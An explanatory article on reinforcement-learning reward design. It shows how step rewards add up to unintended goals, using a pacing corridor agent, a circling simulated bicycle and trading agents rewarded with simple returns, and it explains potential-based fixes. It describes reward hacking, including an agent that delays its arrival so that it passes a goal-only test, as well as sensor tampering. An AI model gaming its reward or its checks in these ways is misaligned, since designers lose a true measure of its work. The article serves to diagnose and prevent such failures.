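# Per-step reward terms that add up to an unintended objective in reinforcement learning

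## How can a reward that is sensible at every step add up to the wrong goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a physics simulation of a bicycle. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward, which is its only feedback. The environment then moves to a new state for the next step. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or a time limit is reached. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

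The quantity that training pushes up is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Often later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 1, this is a plain sum. For γ < 1, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

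Designers write rewards one step at a time. A reward function specifies how much reward the agent gets for taking a given action in a given state. It is usually the sum of several reward terms, such as a reward for reaching the destination, a smaller one for staying in lane, and a deduction for burning fuel. A designer who checks that each term is reasonable has checked only the reward at a single step. The agent maximises the return, which adds up rewards over many steps, and the behaviour with the highest return can be very different from what the designer intended.

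### Why designers pay for more than success

For many tasks, the natural reward is given only at the end, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward matches the intended objective, meaning what the designer wants from the whole episode, but it is hard to learn from. Roy points out that an agent with only a sparse reward explores without feedback until it happens to reach the solution. That can take a long time. An agent that steps left or right at random from the closed end of a corridor needs about 100 steps on average to reach a square ten places away, and about 10,000 to reach one a hundred places away.

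Designers add dense rewards, which give the agent some reward at most or all steps. A term meant only to speed up learning, rather than to state the goal, is called a shaping reward. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises designers to use the reward to communicate only what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. But when Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 92% said they had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. The paper also notes that Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice in one example, where they add a bonus to encourage exploration.

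### A corridor where pacing pays better than arriving

An agent starts on square 0 of a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, and can step left or right. Reaching square 10 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode; otherwise, the episode ends after 100 steps. To guide the agent, the designer adds a shaping reward of 1 for each step towards square 10 and 0 for each step away. Rewards are not discounted for now.

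Each term in this reward seems sensible on its own. A step towards the goal earns a reward because it is progress, a step away earns nothing, and reaching the goal earns ten times as much as any single step towards it.

An agent that walks straight to the goal takes ten steps, collects 1 for each and 10 for arriving, and ends with a return of 20. An agent that walks to square 4 and then paces between squares 4 and 5 until time runs out never finishes the task, but its return is 52. It earns 4 on the way to square 4. Half of the remaining 96 steps go forward, from 4 to 5, and earn 1 each, which adds 48, while the steps back earn nothing.

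Pacing doesn't overtake the straight walk until step 37. A designer who compared the two with a limit of 30 steps would have seen pacing earn 17 and the straight walk 20, and might have concluded that the reward was fine. An agent that counts its steps can earn more than pacing by delaying its arrival until exactly step 100. It takes 55 steps forward and 45 back and collects the payment at the end, for a return of 65. This is arguably a worse outcome than pacing, because the agent passes any test that only checks whether it reached the goal.

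### Return as reward times visits

The corridor is easier to understand if we group the rewards by the kind of step that produced them instead of adding them up in order of time.

| Step | Reward each time | Times taken, walking straight | Times taken, pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four steps from square 0 to square 4 | 1 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Square 4 to square 5 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| Square 5 back to square 4 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
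| The five steps from square 5 to square 10 | 1 | 1 each | 0 |
| Arrival bonus at square 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Return** | | **20** | **52** |

This regrouping works for any reward that depends only on the state and the action. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that an agent following policy π is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is then a sum over times of a sum over state–action pairs, and one can swap the order of the two sums:

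$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} p_t(s,a)\,R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t p_t(s,a)}_{F^\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call these numbers the visit counts in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). If the reward also depends on the next state, the same formula holds with a count for each transition.

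The designer chooses $R$, but the policy determines $F$ within the limits of the environment, and training can increase $F$ wherever $R$ is positive. A step reward much smaller than the goal reward can therefore outweigh it if the agent can collect the step reward repeatedly and the goal reward only once. In the corridor, the reward for arriving would have to exceed 42 for walking straight to beat pacing between squares 4 and 5. If the time limit were 1,000 steps, pacing would return 502, and the reward for arriving would have to exceed 492. So a designer can't judge whether a step reward is small without knowing how many times the agent can earn it.

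Discounting makes later visits count for less. With γ = 0.99, the 48 visits to the step from 4 to 5 count for about 29.9, and pacing still has the higher return, 33.8 to 18.7. With γ = 0.9, the same visits count for only about 3.5, and the straight walk has the higher return, 10.4 to 6.9. The same reward function therefore favors pacing at one γ and the straight walk at another, even though many practitioners treat γ as a tuning parameter of the learning algorithm. Lowering γ is not much of a cure, because it also shrinks the value of a distant goal. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the hundredth step is worth only about 0.0003 at the start.

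Roy lists this accumulation over time, along with discounting and the competition between reward terms, among the reasons why designers find it so hard to foresee the effects of changing a reward function. Booth and colleagues found some direct evidence that experts overlook it. They asked 30 expert practitioners to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function for an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. In 53% of cases, the policy that maximised the expert's reward function departed significantly from what the expert had wanted. Most participants had used the reward to rate how good each action was in each state by itself, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. Thirty people and one toy environment are a small basis for generalising, but the mistake would probably be harder to avoid in a realistic environment.

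### Where this failure sits within reward hacking

The pacing agent's behavior is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high return from the written reward while doing badly on the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues define a pair of reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent trains on, as hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose that the true reward in the corridor is just the 10 for arriving. Switching from walking straight to pacing then raises the proxy return from 20 to 52 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0, so this pair is hackable.

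One of their examples has the same arithmetic without any repetition. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom therefore gets a proxy reward of 2, against 1 for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner values the clean kitchen more (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, the proxy would rank these two options correctly. The proxy gets the individual values wrong in both cases, but it conflicts with the owner's preferences only when the errors add up to enough to reverse a ranking.

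The definition is strict, as its inventors admit. They prove that when policies can choose actions at random, any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them values all policies equally. A hackable reward may still not lead to hacking, because training may never find the bad policy. They cite an experimental study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built proxy rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five.

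The odds look worse than that for the corridor. The agent can collect the reward for stepping forward from its first move, but it has to reach the far end to get the reward for arriving. The shaping reward might seem to work for a while, as the agent drifts to the right and reaches the goal more often. The trouble would start once training finds policies that turn back before the end. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier experiments, where the true and proxy returns rose together until the true return suddenly collapsed.

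DeepMind (2020), the AI laboratory, attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task. The learning algorithm is working correctly, and in the corridor a better one would only find the 52, or the 65, sooner.

Reward hacking also includes reward tampering, or "wireheading", in which an agent with enough reach interferes with the physical device that computes its reward, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. The pacing agent is not tampering, because it receives only the reward that the designer's rule awards. Skalse and colleagues consider the line between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat blurry, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. The distinction is still useful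 to a designer, because protecting the score counter better would not change the rule that rewards pacing in the corridor.

Some rewards are already wrong at a single step. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and simply closes its eyes. One step is enough to expose the fault, because the reward is high while the robot's eyes are shut and the room is dirty. No single step in the corridor shows such a fault. They also suggest capping rewards as a partial defence, and add that the cap may need to apply to the total instead of to each step. In the corridor, a cap of 1 per step would leave pacing untouched and cut only the reward for arriving, whereas a cap of 10 on the total shaping reward would limit pacing to 10 and leave the straight walk at 20.

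The corridor's reward of 0 for stepping back can fairly be called wrong, but only in combination with the 1 for stepping forward, and the error shows only when the agent goes forward and back again. If each step back gave a reward of −1, the pacing agent would finish its 100 steps with a return of 4, because each step back would cancel the reward for a step forward, leaving only the number of the agent's last square minus that of its first.

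## How does a telescoping sum show what a reward term pays for?

The pacing agent's return fell from 52 to 4 once each step back cost it 1, and there is a way to see this without adding up a hundred rewards. Give every square of the corridor a number Φ for its closeness to the goal, so that square 0 has Φ = 0, square 4 has Φ = 4 and square 10 has Φ = 10. Such a number, attached to each state, is a potential. The corrected reward for a step is then just the change in potential, Φ(next square) − Φ(current square). If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, these rewards sum to

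$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Arriving at a state adds its potential and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so the total is the last potential minus the first. This is a telescoping sum. The pacing agent ends on square 4, so it gets 4 from the term. The agent that walks straight to the goal gets 10 − 0 = 10 from the term and another 10 for arriving.

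The total reward from this term no longer depends on the route or the time limit. Pacing now gets 4 whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 1,000. No behaviour can get more than 10 from this term, so the designer no longer has to guess which odd behaviours training might find.

### The loop test

A loop is a sequence of steps that brings the agent back to the state it started from. The last potential then equals the first, so a reward term that is a difference of potentials sums to zero around the loop. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography over the states, where a loop is like a hike that ends where it began, with as much climbing as descending.

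The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a smaller example than the corridor. Four states lie in a row in front of a goal with a reward of 100, and each step between them has a reward of −1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward now yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so a round trip yields 1, and with unlimited time the agent gets more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. Klassen then gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and uses the change in potential as the bonus. A step back now yields −4, so a round trip yields −2, the same as without a bonus. A bonus of 1.5 for forward steps alone would also have kept the round trip negative, at −0.5. A loop therefore adds to the agent's total reward only when its bonus exceeds the penalties from the other reward terms for the same steps.

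Conversely, if a term sums to zero around every loop and the agent can get from any state to any other, the term is a difference of potentials, even if the designer never thought of it as one. The potential Φ(s) can be defined as the sum of the term along any route from a fixed reference state to s, because all such routes have the same sum. If routes A and B both lead to s, following either one and then returning by the same path completes a loop that sums to zero, so A and B must have equal sums. Adding a step from s to s′ turns a route to s into a route to s′, so the term on that step must equal Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This makes loops useful as a test, because a term that is not a difference of potentials must have a nonzero sum around some loop. If that sum is positive, the agent can repeat the loop and collect it for as long as time allows.

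Although there are endlessly many loops, checking a few small ones is usually enough. Every loop in a corridor consists of steps that the agent later retraces, so it is enough to check each pair of neighbouring squares. On an open floor of square tiles, the loop around each block of four tiles must also be checked. If there is a pillar in the middle of the floor, the loop around it must be checked separately. For example, if the agent earns 1 for every degree it moves clockwise around the pillar and −1 for every degree anticlockwise, going back and forth earns nothing, and neither does any small loop to one side, but a full clockwise lap earns 360. This reward is fine for a race, where the agent should complete laps, but bad for a task where it should go to a door.

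The loop test can't catch a bad reward for a step that the agent cannot undo. Arriving at square 10 ends the episode, so no loop contains that step, and the reward of 10 for arriving passes. A reward of 1,000 for walking off a cliff would pass for the same reason. The test only detects rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly, so the designer has to judge a one-time reward by asking whether reaching the final state should earn it.

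### Gradient and curl

The energy needed to lift a box depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the path between them. Physicists call a force with this property conservative. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes the analogy with rewards in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. It treats an MDP as a graph, with states as points and possible steps as arrows between them. A potential assigns a number to each point, and a reward function assigns a number to each arrow. The gradient of a potential is the reward function given by the differences in potential along the arrows. The return is the analogue of a line integral, which adds up a field along a path.

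Their main addition to the ordinary calculus of graphs is the discount factor. They define the gradient as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ in front of the next state's potential. The sum still telescopes, because the γΦ(s′) from one step carries the same overall weight as the −Φ(s′) from the step after it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first part goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Adding such a term therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal, as *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves.

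With discounting, the plain loop test no longer works, because going around a loop of T steps from s gives (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s) instead of zero. Jenner and colleagues instead compare two routes with the same start, end and number of steps, which must have equal discounted sums. The number of steps has to match because a shorter route would give the final potential a larger weight. For endless routes, they also prove the converse, that if all routes from any given state have the same discounted sum, the reward function must be the gradient of some bounded potential.

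Their local test is the curl, which in physics measures how much a field swirls. Here, it is the difference in discounted reward between a pair of two-step routes that start and end in the same states. They call this pair a diamond. A gradient has zero curl on every diamond. For the converse, they need a graph in which, whenever the agent can take two different steps from a state, both routes can meet again one step later.

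The corridor shows why the theorem requires diverging routes to meet again. A reward of 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back equals half the signed change plus a flat ½ for every step, since ½ + ½ = 1 and −½ + ½ = 0. The signed half telescopes, so the problem comes entirely from the flat ½. On any diamond, both sides have two steps, so the flat ½ adds the same amount to each and its curl is zero everywhere. It still favours pacing, because an agent that reaches square 10 stops collecting it. The theorem doesn't apply here because the agent can step from square 9 to square 10, where the episode ends, or to square 8, and these two routes never meet again. The plain loop test, which ignores discounting, detects the problem because stepping from square 4 to 5 and back collects the ½ twice.

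Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function on a finite graph is the sum of a gradient, which is the part that telescopes, and a remainder with zero divergence. The split is unique once the weights of the steps and states are chosen. Zero divergence means that the rewards on the steps out of each state balance the discounted rewards on the steps into it. In a corridor without discounting, where the agent can walk both ways between all neighbouring squares, weighting all steps equally gives exactly the split above, with half the signed change as the gradient and ½ per step as the remainder. In a small environment, a designer could compute the split numerically for any term. In a video game with more states than anyone can list, it is probably more useful as a way of thinking, in which the designer sets aside whatever telescopes and examines the rest closely.

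### Four ways to reward closeness

A designer can turn the same Φ into a reward in at least four ways. The reward can be the signed change in Φ, the positive part of that change (which counts steps forward and ignores steps back, as in the original corridor), the level of Φ on the square where the agent lands, or the percentage change in Φ. All four give more for a step from square 4 to 5 than for a step from 5 to 4, so they look right to someone who checks only single steps. The returns below include the 10 for arriving and are undiscounted.

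| Reward for closeness | Sum for 4 → 5 → 4 | Return, walking straight | Return, pacing between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Positive part of the change | 1 | 20 | 52 |
| Level of Φ | 9 | 65 | 442 |
| Percentage change | 0.05 | 12.8 | 4.2 |

The signed change pays for where the agent ends up relative to where it began, and for nothing else.

The positive part of any number x is ½(|x| + x), so summing the positive parts of an agent's moves over an episode gives half its total movement plus half its net movement. For a pacing agent that moves 100 squares in total and 4 net, the sum is ½(100 + 4) = 52. Net movement can't exceed 10, but total movement can keep growing for as long as the episode lasts. Similarly, a hiker paid for each metre of ascent could keep earning all day by going up and down one small hill.

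Rewarding the level of Φ at each step gives a total that measures closeness accumulated over time. If the agent may also stand still, it can walk to square 9, wait there for the remaining 91 steps and collect 45 + 819 = 864, against 65 for finishing. The reward for arriving would have to exceed 809 for finishing at once to be better than never finishing. But no arrival reward would make finishing at once the best choice, because the agent could wait on square 9 and step onto square 10 at the end, collecting the same arrival reward plus 810 more for waiting. The level would be a sensible reward for a task such as keeping a drone above a landing pad, where the designer wants closeness at every moment.

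Percentage change is the only one of these four rewards for which the best place to pace is right next to the start. The step from square k to the next is a rise of 1/k and the step back is a fall of 1/(k + 1), so every round trip gains 1/(k(k + 1)). The gain is largest between squares 1 and 2, where the step forward is +100% and the step back is −50%, for a total of +50%. An agent that paces there for the whole episode ends with a return of 25.5, twice what it would get for walking straight. (The first step, off square 0, has no percentage change, so it counts as 0 here.) Pacing between squares 4 and 5 earns less than finishing, so a designer who tested only that loop might miss the problem.

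### Percentage changes and the bonus for volatility

People in finance often think in percentage changes, but these don't generally sum to the overall percentage change. If a share falls from 100 to 50 and climbs back to 100, its percentage changes are −50% and +100%. They sum to +50%, although the price ends where it started.

Finance has its own name for a percentage change in value, the simple return, which is unrelated to the return in reinforcement learning. If a portfolio goes from value $V_t$ to $V_{t+1}$, its simple return is $r_t = V_{t+1}/V_t - 1$. The log return is $\ln(1+r_t)$, which equals $\ln V_{t+1} - \ln V_t$. Log returns are thus differences of a potential, the logarithm of wealth, and they telescope to $\ln(V_T/V_0)$. Simple returns do not, and the standard series for the logarithm shows by how much they miss:

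$$\ln(1+r)=r-\frac{r^2}{2}+\frac{r^3}{3}-\dots \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_t r_t\approx \ln\frac{V_T}{V_0}+\frac12\sum_t r_t^2$$

The simple returns add up to the log growth of the portfolio plus about half the sum of their squares. The squares are positive whether the price rises or falls, so the extra part rewards volatility, meaning the size of the ups and downs. The approximation is rough for changes as large as 50% or 100%, but the extra part is never negative, because a simple return r is never smaller than ln(1 + r), and the two are equal only when the price doesn't change.

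Suppose an agent faces ten rounds in which its whole portfolio gains 50% and then loses 40%. Each round adds 10% to the sum of simple returns, so the total after ten rounds is +100%. But each round also multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. An agent that maximises the sum would choose these rounds over holding cash and lose almost two thirds of its money. Log returns give the correct final wealth, because each round contributes 0.405 − 0.511, the total is −1.05, and e to the power of −1.05 is about 0.35. Half the sum of the squared simple returns is ½(0.25 + 0.16) = 0.205 per round, or 2.05 over ten rounds, which is the gap between the two totals, +1.00 and −1.05.

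Real daily price moves are smaller than this, but their squares add up over a year. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, trained trading agents on the history of Tesla shares and Bitcoin. They give an annualised volatility of 60.3% for Tesla from 2010 to 2022 and 65.0% for Bitcoin from 2014 to 2022. Half the square of these figures is 18 and 21 percentage points a year. An agent that kept all its money in either asset and was rewarded with simple daily returns would get roughly that much reward on top of the log growth. It would get a similar bonus for betting all its money on a fall, because squaring removes the sign. For an asset with a volatility of 15%, the bonus would be about 1 point a year.

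### When it is right to add up percentages

The sum of simple returns is still the correct total for a trader who stakes the same amount in every period. Someone who always stakes $100 wins $50 and loses $40 in each of the ten rounds and ends up $100 ahead, which is 100% of the stake. A trader who reinvests everything gets the same percentage returns, but they apply to a changing amount of money, so that trader ends up with 35% of the original wealth.

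In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, an early paper on the subject, Moody and Saffell make nearly the same distinction. They consider additive profits appropriate when each trade is for a fixed number of shares or contracts, as is often the case in small futures accounts, and multiplicative profits appropriate when the trader invests a fixed fraction of accumulated wealth. Their additive formula uses price changes in money rather than percentages, so the changes telescope. Someone who holds one share while it goes from 100 to 50 and back loses 50 and then gains 50. Percentages add up correctly when the amount of money at stake stays the same, which here means buying a second share at 50. That trader makes 50, but needs enough cash in reserve to restore the stake after a loss.

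So the designer of a trading agent needs to know whether its stake grows and shrinks with its portfolio. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) uses the portfolio's daily simple return as the reward. Its reasons make sense for a single day: a positive return indicates a profitable strategy, the return doesn't depend on how many shares the agent owns, and the agent gets feedback every day. But when this agent decides to buy, it converts as much of its cash as possible into shares, so its stake is its whole portfolio and the bonus for volatility applies.

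The same paper says that its criterion does not exactly correspond to maximising profit but is very close. For a share that moves by 2% on a typical day, the bonus is about 0.02% a day, or 5% over a year of 252 trading days, so how close it is depends on how much the share moves. The criterion is further from the paper's stated goal, the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Maximising the sum of simple returns maximises the average return but ignores the standard deviation.

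### What other trading agents maximise

Log returns are a common reward. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (2017) starts from the portfolio's final value. The agent controls neither its initial investment nor the length of the run, so maximising the final value is equivalent to maximising the average log return, which the paper uses as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) write out the telescoping sum. They choose log returns as one of their rewards because compound growth is not additive.

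*Financial Trading as a Game* (2018) also prefers log returns because they are additive, although its agent trades a constant size. With a constant size, changes in the account's money value would have telescoped just as well, to the final value minus the initial one. Both rewards rank certain outcomes the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. With log returns, doubling the account adds as much reward as halving it removes, while with changes in money it adds twice as much.

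Neagu and colleagues subtract the market's log return from the agent's at each step. The undiscounted sum of these differences over an episode is the logarithm of the agent's final wealth relative to that of someone who bought and held the asset. If the agent's trades are too small to move prices, as they assume, the market's return is the same for every policy. Subtracting it then doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does make the reward less noisy.

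Using log returns as the reward removes the bonus for volatility but adds no separate penalty for it. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) objects that a reward based only on cumulative log returns ignores risk and is likely to produce highly volatile agents. This objection seems right if the designer wants a high Sharpe ratio. It matters less to an investor who cares only about long-run growth, because log growth already falls when returns vary more around the same average.

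Moody and Saffell wanted to maximise the Sharpe ratio itself, and a ratio of an average to a standard deviation does not break up into rewards for single steps. Their solution is the differential Sharpe ratio. They keep moving averages of the returns and of their squares, $A_t$ and $B_t$, which forget the past at a rate η, and compute a running Sharpe ratio $S_t$ from them. They then work out how much the latest return changes $S_t$, to first order in η:

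$$S_t\approx S_{t-1}+\eta D_t,\qquad D_t=\frac{B_{t-1}\,\Delta A_t-\tfrac12 A_{t-1}\,\Delta B_t}{(B_{t-1}-A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here ΔA is the latest return minus the old average return, and ΔB is the same difference for squared returns. The reward for the step is $D_t$, which is approximately a difference of potentials, with the running Sharpe ratio as the potential. Without discounting, the rewards therefore sum to about $(S_T - S_0)/\eta$. The sum is approximate because each step leaves out terms of order η², which could add up to a significant error over a very long episode.

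They tested systems that switched between US shares and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994. Their learning method reached an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a competing algorithm and 0.34 for buying and holding shares. The test compared learning methods, so it gives little evidence on whether the differential Sharpe ratio is a better reward than log returns.

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) still uses this reward as the main one for a stock-trading environment, and subtracts a penalty for drawdown, the fall from the portfolio's highest value so far. The penalty is proportional to the square of each increase in drawdown and isn't reversed when the portfolio recovers, so it is again a positive part, but squared. A portfolio that dips and recovers five times is penalized for all five dips. A fall of 10 percentage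 points in one day adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 before scaling, whereas ten daily falls of 1 point add 10 × 0.01² = 0.001, a tenth as much. A designer who fears sudden crashes may want that, but the term does not measure how deep the drawdown becomes.

*A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) warns that a reward based on a single measure, such as cumulative return or the Sharpe ratio, can lead to reward hacking. It proposes combining annualised return, a penalty for downside risk, performance against a benchmark and the Treynor ratio, which compares returns with an asset's exposure to the market. Using more terms may make any one of them harder to exploit, but it also means the designer has more sums to work out.

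### When the discount factors don't match

A difference of potentials telescopes exactly only if the reward term and the return use the same γ. There are two ways to get this wrong, and each leaves extra terms in the sum.

In one case, the term is the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the agent maximises a discounted return. Collecting the two contributions of each intermediate state gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

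The leftover is (1 − γ) times a discounted sum of Φ. It is a weak form of the level reward from the corridor, so it favours an agent that gets close early and stays close. With γ = 0.99, stepping from square 4 to 5 and back yields 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 instead of nothing, and an agent that paces there for the whole episode collects about 0.30 in total. The straight walk has a discounted return of 18.7, so the gain from pacing hardly matters.

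Longer loops leave the agent with more reward after discounting. Suppose an agent walks to square 9, stands there for 82 steps and returns to square 0 by the hundredth step. Without discounting, its rewards would sum to zero. At γ = 0.99 they sum to 5.2, because the penalties for walking back come later than the rewards for walking out and are discounted more. The factor 1 − γ is only 0.01, but it multiplies a sum over the whole episode, so the total can approach the highest potential.

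Trading agents rewarded with log returns often have this problem. *Financial Trading as a Game* describes its agent as maximising discounted log returns. Neagu and colleagues also define their objective with a γ below 1, although their rewards add up to the log of relative wealth only without discounting. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that an agent gains 0.10 on the market in log terms on the first day of a trading year, loses 0.10 on the last, and matches it on the days between. The agent finishes level with the market, but its discounted total is +0.092 because the last day's loss has a weight of only 0.08. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* avoids this by giving every period in an episode the same weight.

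The opposite mistake is to write the term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and then add it up without discounting. This gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The intermediate states now contribute −(1 − γ) times the sum of their Φ values. With γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to the square number, the agent loses 0.09 for each step it stays on square 9. If it walks there and waits until step 100, the term gives it 0.36 in total, compared with 9.45 if it walks straight to square 10. In this example, the term happens to favor the intended behavior.

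The shaping term rewards standing still if the potentials are negative. This happens with the natural choice of Φ as minus the distance to the goal, which gives Φ = −10 on square 0 and Φ = 0 on square 10. Standing still on square 0 then earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. Over an episode of 100 steps, this adds up to 10, which is less than the 20.45 for walking straight to the goal (10.45 from the shaping term and 10 for arriving). Over 1,000 steps, standing still earns 100. If the return is also discounted with γ = 0.99, the straight walk is better again, with a return of 19.1 against just under 10 for standing still for 1,000 steps.

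## Why do agents go in circles when they are paid for progress?

The corridor is a made-up case, but a simulated bicycle did much the same thing in an early experiment with shaping rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the task of staying upright while riding to a particular place.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes the first stage, in which the agent only had to learn to balance a bicycle. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the first and second derivatives of the tilt, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over, after which the bicycle started again from the same spot. In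 one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

The 1998 paper uses Sarsa(λ), which estimates the return that follows each action in each state and corrects these estimates after every step. It also keeps a fading record of recent choices, so a fall lowers the estimates for the last several handlebar movements, not just the final one. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 time steps for such a record.

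Punishing the agent for falling gives it no information about where to go, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that in their first experiments they did not punish the agent for riding away from the goal. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, which they say the reward function "actually rewarded".

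### What a lap pays

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and 0 for every metre it moves away. This reward is the positive part of the change in closeness, as in the original corridor. If the bicycle rides in a circle of radius $r$ with the goal outside it, it is farthest from the goal at one end of a diameter and nearest at the other. Half of each lap therefore brings it exactly $2r$ closer, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. A lap earns 40 for a radius of 20 metres and 100 for a radius of 50 metres, however far away the goal is.

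Since a lap is $2\pi r$ metres long, the agent gets paid for a fraction

$$\frac{2r}{2\pi r}=\frac{1}{\pi}\approx 0.32$$

of the distance it rides. The radius cancels, so this reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a circle of 20 metres to one of 50. The size of the circles probably depended on what the agent could ride without falling.

Riding straight at the goal earns reward for every metre, at about three times the rate of circling, but that reward stops on arrival. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, the straight ride earns 1,000. Circling earns the same after about 3.1 kilometres of riding, which is 10 laps at a radius of 50 metres or 25 laps at 20 metres. After that, circling earns more unless the reward for arriving makes up the difference.

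This explains why circling earned reward, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent settled on it. Over any ride shorter than 3.1 kilometres, heading straight for the goal would have earned more, and discounting favours the straight ride further because its rewards come sooner. A circle is also not a very good loop, since a long, thin oval pointing at the goal earns reward for nearly half its length. In a very long episode, the best policy would be to ride most of the way to the goal before starting to loop, but this agent circled its starting point.

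More likely, the agent got stuck. A bicycle that is always turning faces the goal once per lap without steering towards it, so circling may have been the first thing the agent learned that reliably earned reward. If so, the reward function was at fault for giving circling a positive total when it should have earned nothing, so the agent had less incentive to stop.

A signed difference, which penalises each metre away from the goal as much as it rewards each metre closer, would have removed the reward for a lap. A smaller penalty isn't enough. If the penalty per metre is half the reward per metre, a lap still earns a net reward of $r$. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of benchmark tasks, uses the signed difference. The reward at each step is the previous distance to the goal minus the current one, multiplied by a constant.

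The designer could also penalise every metre ridden, in any direction. The penalty would have to exceed 0.32 per metre to stop circles from earning a net reward, and 0.5 to rule out even the thinnest ovals. Riding straight at the goal would still earn up to 0.5 per metre. This fix is clumsier than using the signed difference, because the designer has to know which loop earns the most per metre to set the penalty, whereas the signed difference gives every loop a total reward of zero.

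Later accounts of the bicycle often change the details. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe small circles and infinite reward, but the circles were 100 metres across and training runs are finite. Parr (2024), in a set of lecture slides called *Shaping*, describes a designer adding a reward for balancing, and suggests that the agent might circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could also happen, but it is a different fault, because a balancing reward rewards the agent for every moment it stays upright, wherever it rides, and penalising movement away from the goal wouldn't remove that reward.

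### The bicycle problem on a grid

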